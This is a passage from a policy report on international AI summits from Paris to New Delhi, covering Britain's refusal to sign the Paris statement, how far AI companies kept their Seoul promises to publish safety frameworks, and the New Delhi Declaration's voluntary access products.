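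In the House of Lords on 29 April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked which words the government "wanted removing" to make the declaration acceptable. Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to the record of the debate. If he did, the letter does not appear to be public. He did not correct Kramer's assumption that Britain wanted words removed, although the official reasons suggest that it wanted some added.

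On 7 July the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked again why Britain had refused to sign (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, answered, and she too promised a letter. In this one, which is public and dated 24 July, Twycross (2025) repeated, almost word for word, the two reasons Downing Street had given in February, and identified no disputed passage.

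Governments often reuse agreed wording, so the repetition proves little. The missing detail matters more, because Vallance's offer to Kramer implies that the government could have given it.

### Which Paris texts did Britain sign?

British ministers cited other agreements, including the coalition on environmentally sustainable AI, as evidence that Britain had not rejected the summit. According to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition, Britain was one of ten governments that supported the coalition. The American government did not support it, although Nvidia, IBM, AMD and Salesforce joined.

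The cybersecurity agreement was apparently *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed it with agencies from countries including Germany, Italy and South Korea. The agencies advised organisations to assess risks, map their supply chains and keep monitoring their AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *France's ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems*. Practical advice from technical agencies is much easier to sign than a statement by national leaders.

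In an answer in March, Clark added a third agreement, on AI's effects on the workforce, but the evidence for it is weaker. Downing Street and Twycross mentioned only the other two, and *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's statements on labour and on military AI. There may have been more than one text on work, which would explain the contradiction.

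Britain's support for the sustainability coalition suggests that ministers objected to something in the Paris statement other than the word "sustainable", which the Americans reportedly wanted to remove.

### Was national security the real reason?

There is fairly good evidence that the statement was weak on governance and security and that the British government cared about those subjects at home, as one would expect if Downing Street's explanation was true.

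The text was weak. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who had attacked the draft, told Sky News that its only method for achieving safety was an open and inclusive process, which he called "completely meaningless" (quoted by Carroll (2025) in *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*). Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the UK government for not signing, but she also told Computer Weekly that the statement contained "no tools" for holding technology companies accountable.

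However, a footnote limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", and it was already in the version that EU governments received on 7 February. If Britain wanted the text to cover defence, it was asking for something the organisers had ruled out beforehand. The footnote also describes this limit as "in line with the approach of previous Summits", which Britain had hosted or co-hosted.

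But national security covers more than defence. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot to plan a biological attack is misusing a civil system, and governments at Bletchley had warned about such dangers. Britain could have asked for a similar warning in Paris without changing the footnote, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, three days after refusing to sign the statement. It said the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ministers can hardly have planned these changes in three days, so their interest in security probably began before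 the summit.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave his reasons in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on 24 February. Kyle (2025) wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had shown a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Britain's AI institute thus kept loss of control on its agenda after dropping "safety" from its name.

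The official explanation leaves unclear why weak wording was a reason to refuse. Britain had signed loose language before, including the Seoul ministers' cautious sentence about risk thresholds, and signing a bland statement would not have stopped it from doing more on security. Michael Birtwistle, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly" the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

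### Did Britain follow Washington?

The British government denied several times that it was following the American lead. "This isn't about the US", a Downing Street spokesman said on the day. The next morning, the communities minister Alex Norris said "that's not how we make decisions", according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025). When reporters asked about American influence, Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", The Guardian reported. This was odd, because The Times had published a list of American demands the day before.

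If Britain was following the Americans, it would probably have settled its position late, struggled to explain it, and avoided other quarrels with the new administration. The events of 11 February fit the first two well. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the British institute, had also recommended this course before the summit. He told Transformer that signing a text like the leaked draft would not be in the Trump administration's interests. If so, he said, Britain "should strongly consider also declining to sign".

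A Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of the US" and that American companies might stop working with the British institute if they thought the country was becoming too restrictive. The institute was vulnerable to this because it could test models mainly with developers' permission. Trade was another consideration. Trump had just announced tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC reported that Britain was trying to stay on good terms with Washington while building closer ties with the EU.

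The renaming of the institute is also a hint of British alignment with the United States. The announcement said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", two subjects that Vance had raised in Paris. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* points out that the institute's remit at its launch in 2023 ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control. A critic quoted by UKAuthority was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. Kyle replied, in effect, that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security "from the start".

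Some evidence suggests that Britain made its decision independently of the United States. Britain joined the sustainability coalition without the United States. On 10 February, the day before Vance spoke, Kyle promised not to soften Britain's online safety rules to please Washington, and said that Britain would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including those of American companies. Vance objected to foreign rules of this kind. Britain also did not share the reported American dislike of multilateral bodies. Shortly before the summit, a UK minister reaffirmed the government's commitment to working on AI through the G7, G20 and United Nations.

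Britain was therefore not copying American policy on everything, but it might have decided that signing this statement was not worth a disagreement with Washington. Because the statement was non-binding, refusing to sign it was a small concession, much smaller than giving up Britain's own online safety law.

### Was it about growth?

In January 2025 the British government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which set out how AI could raise growth and productivity. With those priorities, it might well have seen the Paris text as a source of future burdens on business. The phrase "too restrictive" fits this explanation better than the official one. So does Downing Street's insistence on "opportunity", a word the Starmer government had adopted a month before Vance used it.

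UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that environmental responsibility had to be balanced with the industry's need for more energy. But the British government signed the sustainability text, so it cannot have shared this concern strongly.

A wish for growth doesn't explain why Britain refused to sign, because countries with equally ambitious plans for growth signed the statement. France used the summit to attract investment, and India wanted AI for its own development. Both accepted the statement because it didn't require them to give anything up and it listed innovation among its priorities.

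The growth and alignment explanations are more convincing together, because much of the investment Britain wanted was American. An example of the connection is Britain's delayed AI bill, which would have required companies to submit their large language models to the institute for testing. Ministers had planned to introduce it before Christmas 2024 but postponed it until at least summer 2025, according to Labour sources cited in City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Ministers were reconsidering their approach in light of American deregulation and did not want to discourage investment, especially from American companies.

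The most likely explanation is that Britain had genuine complaints about the text and that the American refusal made it easier to act on them. If the United States had signed, it is hard to imagine Britain alone refusing to join some sixty countries over a lack of "practical clarity". This is an inference that no minister or named official has confirmed, and the wording that Vallance promised to Kramer could change it. The official explanation would be much more convincing if it turned out that Britain had asked for a paragraph on biological weapons and France had refused.

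### What did the refusals change?

The refusals had no legal effect because the Paris statement was not binding. Even if both countries had signed, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would not have had to give any government more test results. The companies' Seoul commitments also remained unchanged, because they did not depend on what governments signed in Paris.

Britain also kept its access to frontier models. When the government renamed the institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working with the institute on evaluating AI capabilities, though this commitment was voluntary and covered only his company.

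The refusals damaged the summit as a diplomatic event. The United States, home to most frontier AI developers, and Britain, which had founded the summit series, were both missing from the list of signatories. CSIS noted that the refusals dominated the news. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said the British government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. Matt Warman, a former digital minister who had moved to UKAI, saw the failure to find acceptable wording as a likely "sign of further disagreements to come".

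Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, thought people were paying too much attention to signatures. He told Computer Weekly that the institutions and money coming out of Paris, such as the public interest AI foundation, were "far more important than the communique". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits because this one had produced so few tangible results. India went ahead with the next summit, and Clark said Britain would be "an active and eager participant" in future meetings.

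The delay to Britain's testing bill mattered far more for safety disclosure than the country's refusal to sign the Paris statement. The bill would have given Britain, which has no leading AI industry of its own, a legal right to examine foreign models that signing the statement could not have provided. In her July letter, Twycross still called AI legislation an "ambition" and said it should "minimise burden on businesses".

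## Did the AI companies publish the safety frameworks they had promised by Paris?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework within weeks of the Paris summit, and at least ten of them probably met the deadline of 10 February 2025. Six others had still not published one by December 2025. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that did not address severe risks from frontier AI.

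| Company | Framework by 10 February 2025? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, first in 2023 | Published; rewritten in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes, a "beta" version | Published; second version since April 2025 |
| Google | Yes | Published; version 3.1 since April 2026 |
| Naver | Yes, in 2024 | Published |
| Meta | Yes | Published; new version in April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Published |
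| Amazon | Yes | Published |
| G42 | Yes | Published |
| Cohere | Yes | Published |
| xAI | Draft only | Published in final form in August 2025 |
| Magic | By March 2025 at the latest | Published |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 at the latest | Published |
| IBM | No | Summary of its AI governance practices only |
| Samsung | No | Framework for AI on its own devices only |
| Mistral AI | No | None (June 2026) |
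| Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | No | None (June 2026) |
| Inflection AI | No | None (December 2025) |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | None (December 2025) |
| MiniMax | No | None (December 2025) |
| 01.ai | No | None (December 2025) |

The names come mainly from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, as it stood in March 2025. The evidence on exact dates is less direct. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, graded the sixteen original signatories and announced the results nine days after the deadline. It rated six companies fully compliant, four partly compliant and six short of their promise, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. METR's list includes ten of the original sixteen, the same number that the Midas Project rated fully or partly compliant, so those ten had almost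 certainly published something by the time it announced the results.

The companies that missed the deadline had still not published frameworks by December 2025, when METR listed the same twelve companies as having one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories failed to publish, including all three Chinese signatories. The latest evidence on Mistral and Zhipu is from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and covering events up to 3 June.

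Some of the eight companies that didn't publish could argue that they had nothing to report, because the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, applies only to frontier AI and their models lag well behind. This is only a partial excuse. The companies did not make having frontier models a condition of their promise to publish a framework, and several of the twelve that did publish weren't at the frontier either.

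Mistral is the most awkward case, because it is France's best-known AI developer and France hosted the summit. The company told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that anyone can download its models, so customers can build in the safety controls they need. It also warned against a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. That is a serious argument about who should control AI, but it doesn't explain the missing safety framework. Google DeepMind's framework allows for an open release where the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Mistral could have explained how it makes that judgement, which matters even more for open models because nobody can recall them after they are downloaded.

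### What did the deadline achieve?

The companies' best defence is that the Paris deadline seems to have prompted many of them to publish. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and METR's original comparison in August 2024 covered only three. By March 2025 there were twelve. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the existing frameworks that year. Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 all published in the same short period, which is hard to explain without a deadline.

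These documents also gave outsiders published commitments to hold companies to. Before Seoul, nobody outside Amazon could say what the company considered too dangerous to release. Its framework now lists three areas of concern (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and automated AI research) and rules out deployment if its safeguards fall short. Legislators in the EU and California later based legal duties on such frameworks. Critics who accuse companies of having since weakened their promises also rely on the earlier versions for comparison.

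### Who checked the results?

The summit did very little with the frameworks. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had warned that the credibility of the summit series depended on keeping the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. It asked for progress updates on the frameworks in particular, but the official programme included none.

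Neither France nor Britain appears to have published an assessment of whether the companies kept their commitment, which left the checking to outsiders such as The Midas Project. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and it failed six companies. It listed Meta and xAI among the companies that had not met every part of the commitment, and it found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. These grades are the opinion of one small advocacy group.

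In July 2025, the British minister Feryal Clark answered a parliamentary question about how the government assessed Google's compliance. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), Clark said that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was discussing the frameworks with all major developers. Those discussions may well have been useful, but they were private, so other governments could learn little from them.

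### What do the frameworks contain?

In its comparison of the twelve frameworks, last updated in December 2025, METR looked for nine common elements. Eight roughly match promises the companies made in Seoul. The ninth, a plan for updating the framework, appears in all twelve.

| Element | What Seoul asked for | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Limits on severe risk | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
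| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | Risk assessment | 7 of 12 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| A schedule for testing | Assessment throughout a model's life | 9 of 12 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Protection of model weights | Security measures | 11 of 12 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | Measures to reduce risk | 12 of 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A promise not to deploy | 9 of 12 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
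| Conditions for halting development | A promise not to develop | 8 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Accountability | Internal roles and outside involvement | 12 of 12 | None |

Only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) had every element. Cohere's document barely addresses the severe risks that the Seoul commitments focused on. It concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. The company declined to cover AI systems that copy themselves because it considered the research on them immature.

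METR's counts record only whether a framework contains an element, not how strict it is. xAI's thresholds, for example, are numerical and so unusually easy to check, but the one for dishonesty is not demanding. The company will accept a model for release if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

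The French non-profit SaferAI made a stricter assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance within the company. A framework could score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and vague wording ("we may consider") earned less than a firm promise.

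Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and Nvidia 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 per cent.

These scores look worse than they are. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades of practice and a record of accidents to learn from, and the researchers describe their benchmark as aspirational. They also read only the frameworks, so a company with good internal habits and a thin document would do badly. (SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about that company's third place.)

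Comparing companies with one another avoids much of this difficulty. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 per cent and the median is 20. Companies in other industries have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, so AI developers can't easily claim that nobody knows how to do this. They have a better excuse for their low scores on risk analysis, where even the best practices combined would score only 39 per cent and some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

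Two of the gaps relate directly to the Seoul promises. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining its acceptable level of risk in terms an outsider could verify, although the signatories had agreed that it should be possible to tell when a model crosses a threshold. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

In the Future of Life Institute's index, a panel of seven experts gives the frameworks letter grades. The 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern frameworks. Compared with the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, while Google DeepMind's fell to C and xAI's to D. Mistral received an F. Axios noted that the panel includes prominent critics of the industry, but its ranking of the frameworks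 is close to SaferAI's.

### One framework against the Seoul list

OpenAI's framework is a fair one to examine in detail because it scored near the top in both studies and its April 2025 version was still in force in June 2026.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Companies had promised in Seoul to give specific examples like these. OpenAI says it tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

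OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's equivalent starts at a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. The commitments made in Seoul allowed for such differences.

**Tests.** Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 per cent, the highest score, for explaining how it draws out a model's full abilities so that tests don't miss any. But the Future of Life Institute found no clear link between the thresholds and particular tests or scores. An outsider who read OpenAI's results could therefore disagree with the company about whether a model had reached the High threshold. This falls short of what the signatories agreed in Seoul.

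OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High capability level. A model that reaches the Critical level must also have them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both.

OpenAI's rule for Critical models is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, which matches the most important Seoul promise fairly well. However, the chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision, may accept any remaining risk, and can act without the advisory group. A board committee can reverse the decision. The Seoul text has no clause that lets an executive accept a risk above the threshold.

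OpenAI's safety framework promises outside audits of its security, and outside tests of its other safeguards where the company thinks they are needed and good testers are available. OpenAI also promises to publish results for major releases. But nobody outside the company has to check whether it follows the framework, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no written rule requires it to notify any external body of a serious incident. The British or Indian government, for example, would have to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish or share.

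G42 and Anthropic have gone further on this point. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the procedures worked. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that more companies should commission such reviews, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer is following its own framework.

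### How did companies change their frameworks?

Several companies have revised their frameworks in ways that weaken their promises, and not all of them gave the public explanation that Seoul required.

xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. The final version, six months later, says only that xAI "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" also became something the company may do. xAI dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft too, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, a model it had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The company also released Grok 4 without a model card (a document that describes a model and its test results), despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation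 results.

Google DeepMind's changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 were subtler. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Version 2.0 also named three internal councils that might take part in decisions, which version 3.0 replaces with an "appropriate governance function". The company can now also consider competitors' models when it decides whether a release adds much risk. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Internal practice could be stricter than the simpler public wording suggests, but outsiders cannot check that.

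Anthropic made the most important change. Its earlier policy included a promise to pause training if a model became too capable for the company's security measures. In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic published long arguments for the decision, and Stelling and colleagues treat this as an example of how to revise a framework openly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, up to 3.4.

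By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The industry can reasonably argue that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the world may be no safer and the least careful companies gain ground. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made a similar point about fixed thresholds. But if every company judges its own risk against its rivals' models, each dangerous release makes the next one easier to justify.

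In Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot control. They knew about competition when they signed, and the promise contains no exception for it. A company that would now stop only if others did has retreated from that promise, even if explaining the change satisfies the clause on transparency.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development, a Google manager said on 3 April that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had broken earlier promises by not publishing the report. Google would not tell the magazine directly whether Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part in testing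 the model.

Google then published a brief model card. On 28 April, more than a month after the model's release, it added a 17-page document with details of its evaluations, TIME reported. Google had found "significant" improvements in the model's abilities in areas including hacking, but not yet to a dangerous level. The company mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments (PauseAI, 2025). The signatories rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it.

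Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). The company told TIME that it had shared the model with the British institute and outside experts, including the testing firms Apollo Research and Dreadnode, but that the institute had received it only after the public release.

The complaint is partly right. The parliamentarians have the better argument about the "experimental" label, because under the Seoul text companies should assess risks before they deploy a model, with no exception for early releases. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and nothing in the public record contradicts that. Under the Seoul text, companies can also decide when outside evaluation is "appropriate", so giving the institute late access was not a clear breach.

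The companies also did not promise in Seoul to publish a report on the day they released a model. Google's delay is harder to reconcile with its July 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on all major new models that advanced the state of the art.

Google's silence about outside testers is harder to defend, because the signatories had promised to explain any role outsiders play. Google could have done so in April by saying that the British institute had not tested the model before release. The public learned this only after months of questions from journalists and parliamentarians.

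### How have companies kept other voluntary promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, examines the eight promises that American companies began making to the Biden administration in July 2023, on subjects such as safety testing, security and labels for AI-generated content. Ten of the sixteen companies in the study also signed the separate Seoul commitments, whose introduction repeats the eight promises in condensed form as "current best practices". The results are therefore a useful comparison, but they do not show whether any company met the Paris deadline.

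The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) had the highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

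Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average score was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some had few valuable weights to protect, and others may have kept their security measures secret for good reasons. A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the eight promises did not require companies to publish any.

The Seoul commitments improved on the White House promises by setting a deadline for the frameworks, but not for reports on whether companies were following them. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that companies publish such a report six months after making a promise. Under that rule, the original Seoul signatories would have reported in November 2024, in time for the governments drafting the Paris statement to read the results.

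## How did the New Delhi summit put access and inclusion at the centre?

India organised the fourth summit, held from 16 to 21 February 2026, around how people and countries without AI could get and use it. The agenda did not include the missing safety frameworks. The New Delhi Declaration, the closing text that the Indian government released on 21 February, does not mention them or the Seoul commitments.

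### Three sutras and seven chakras

Indian officials organised the summit around three guiding principles and seven working groups, which they gave the Sanskrit names "sutras" and "chakras". In the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the government linked the first sutra, people, with rights and access to services; the second, planet, with energy-efficient AI; and the third, progress, with growth and productivity. The chakras were meant to turn these principles into policies and projects, and more than 100 countries took part in them.

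Two of the seven groups were called "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". The other five dealt with skills, science, energy and efficiency, shared AI resources, and economic development. The Declaration's headings for the first two themes replace "Safe" with "Secure" and "Inclusion" with "Access".

In CPPR's *India AI Summit*, Varsha Radhakrishnan, a researcher at an Indian think tank, sees an advantage in this modular design. Countries could join only the work that suited them, so nearly 100 took part without having to agree on a single binding text.

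The summit was also far bigger than its predecessors. The Indian government put attendance in New Delhi at about 600,000, according to Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026), published in TIME, reports that the public could enter the venue on the first couple of days, and that the crowds were so large that some delegates missed their own panels. On 19 February the organisers restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security reasons, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then spoke to a hall that was more than half empty.

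The summit was open to visitors but did not necessarily give them a say. CPPR repeats a complaint from the website TechPolicy.Press that political leaders and technology executives had a plenary and a roundtable of their own, while labour leaders and human rights defenders had nothing equivalent.

### Why did exclusion look like the nearer danger?

Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the leaders' part of the summit on 19 February. According to PMIndia's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said that AI "must be democratized" and become a means of inclusion, "especially across the Global South". He also warned against reducing human beings to "mere data points or raw material", a pointed remark given how many Indians use foreign companies' AI products.

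The Indian government argues that AI can do a lot of good in places where doctors, teachers and advisers are scarce. One of its examples is Kisan e-Mitra, a voice chatbot that helps farmers claim a state benefit. It works in 11 regional languages and handles more than 20,000 queries a day. To build services like this, a country needs computing power, data and models, which the Press Information Bureau describes as "unevenly distributed across countries and institutions".

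Language is another barrier. Casovan (2026) recalls in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that it came up in almost every session she attended. She writes that fewer than 20 per cent of people worldwide identify as English speakers, yet most work on AI has been in English. At the summit, India announced eight models of its own, designed for the country's 22 recognised languages.

There is also an economic argument for access. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that the long-term gains from a general-purpose technology come from its spread through the economy. On this view, a country can benefit from AI without training a frontier model, but only if its firms and public offices can afford to use one.

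Most governments can already see what they lose by being excluded from AI, whereas they have to imagine an AI-assisted pandemic. This is a good reason to put access on the agenda but a much weaker reason to take severe risks off it, because adopting AI increases a country's exposure to those risks. A state that runs its hospitals and benefit offices on foreign models has more to lose when those models fail or someone misuses them.

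In PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Modi asked for both AI that is accessible to all and transparent "glass box" safety rules. India was setting up its own AI safety institute at the time. But the Declaration, which came out two days after his speech, does not contain the words "safety" or "transparency".

### What does the New Delhi Declaration contain?

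The Declaration, as published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is about 900 words long. It has a preamble, a short passage on each of the seven themes, and a conclusion. In nearly every passage, the signatories describe something desirable and then mention a voluntary product that one of the working groups had prepared.

| Theme | Main point | Product | How signatories refer to it |
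|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | All countries need affordable AI resources and internet connections | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption can drive development, with open-source tools "where appropriate" | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note of" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security builds trust and so increases the benefits of AI | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | "recognize the development of" |
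| Science | Scientists in more countries need research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note of" |
| Access for social empowerment | AI can bring people knowledge, services and opportunities | An unnamed platform for sharing good practice | "take note of the development of" |
| Human capital | People need skills, from basic AI literacy to vocational training | Principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook | "take note of" |
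| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI's demands on energy and natural resources are growing | Principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook | "recognize" and "take note of" |

The verbs in the last column create no obligations. A government that "takes note of" a document acknowledges that it exists but remains free to ignore it. "Recognize" expresses slightly more support but is not binding either. Each of these verbs appears six times in the Declaration, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. "We will" appears only once, in a promise to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. The Declaration sets no deadline for any of its products and puts nobody in charge of them.

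Only about a quarter of the signatories to the New Delhi Declaration had endorsed the Charter by early March. Some readers mistook noting a product for supporting it. For example, *India the Olympics of AI*, a commentary from Harvard's Ash Center, describes the Charter as "endorsed by signatories to the New Delhi Declaration".

The passage on resources, which is central to the access agenda, commits no money. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called at the summit for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, according to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). The signatories did not take up the idea, and their text does not mention the United Nations. France's expert commission, by contrast, had given figures for such help in 2024.

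In the passage on security, signatories write that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important, but do not specify any. They recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks "that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". This wording would not help a government obtain a frontier developer's test results. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) described the Declaration as aiming to ensure "ethical safeguards and transparency", but neither term appears in the Declaration.

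The Indian government announced 88 endorsements when it released the summit declaration. The minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said they came from 86 countries and two international organisations (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). An early list, in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 entries. A later list from the Ministry of External Affairs adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, bringing the total to 92.

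Those 92 include the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so the number of countries is 90, although some accounts give 91 or 92. This was still over 50% more than in Paris, and it included the United States, Britain, China and Russia.

### What exists of the voluntary products?

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to widen access to the basic ingredients of AI, such as computing power and data, and to support innovation that suits local needs. In early March it had the backing of 22 countries, according to a news agency report in New Kerala, *India AI Summit 2026 Seals $200B+ Investments & Global AI Declaration* (2026). By the end of April, 25 countries and international organisations had backed it, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think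 tank Carnegie India. Since the Charter is voluntary and respects "national laws", a country with plenty of computing power can endorse it without sharing any.

**The Global AI Impact Commons** is an online collection of AI projects that have already worked somewhere. It opened with more than 80 examples from over 30 countries. Each entry follows the same format, so officials can compare results and see what money, staff and technology a project needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. Its developers are now trying it out in African countries that share India's common law tradition and also have little money to spend on courts.

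Such records could help a ministry decide what to buy, because many promising projects in poorer countries never get beyond a pilot. The main difficulty is keeping the collection up to date. Singh and colleagues, whose institute contributed to the Commons, think it needs permanent staff and funding, and suggest adding failed projects. It currently lists only successes, so readers cannot tell how often similar projects fail.

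In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) have a deeper objection to the name "commons". They argue that the people who contribute to a true commons also help run it and get something back. They fear that small countries will put effort into open data and tools that large AI companies then use for free. The Declaration has no rules against this.

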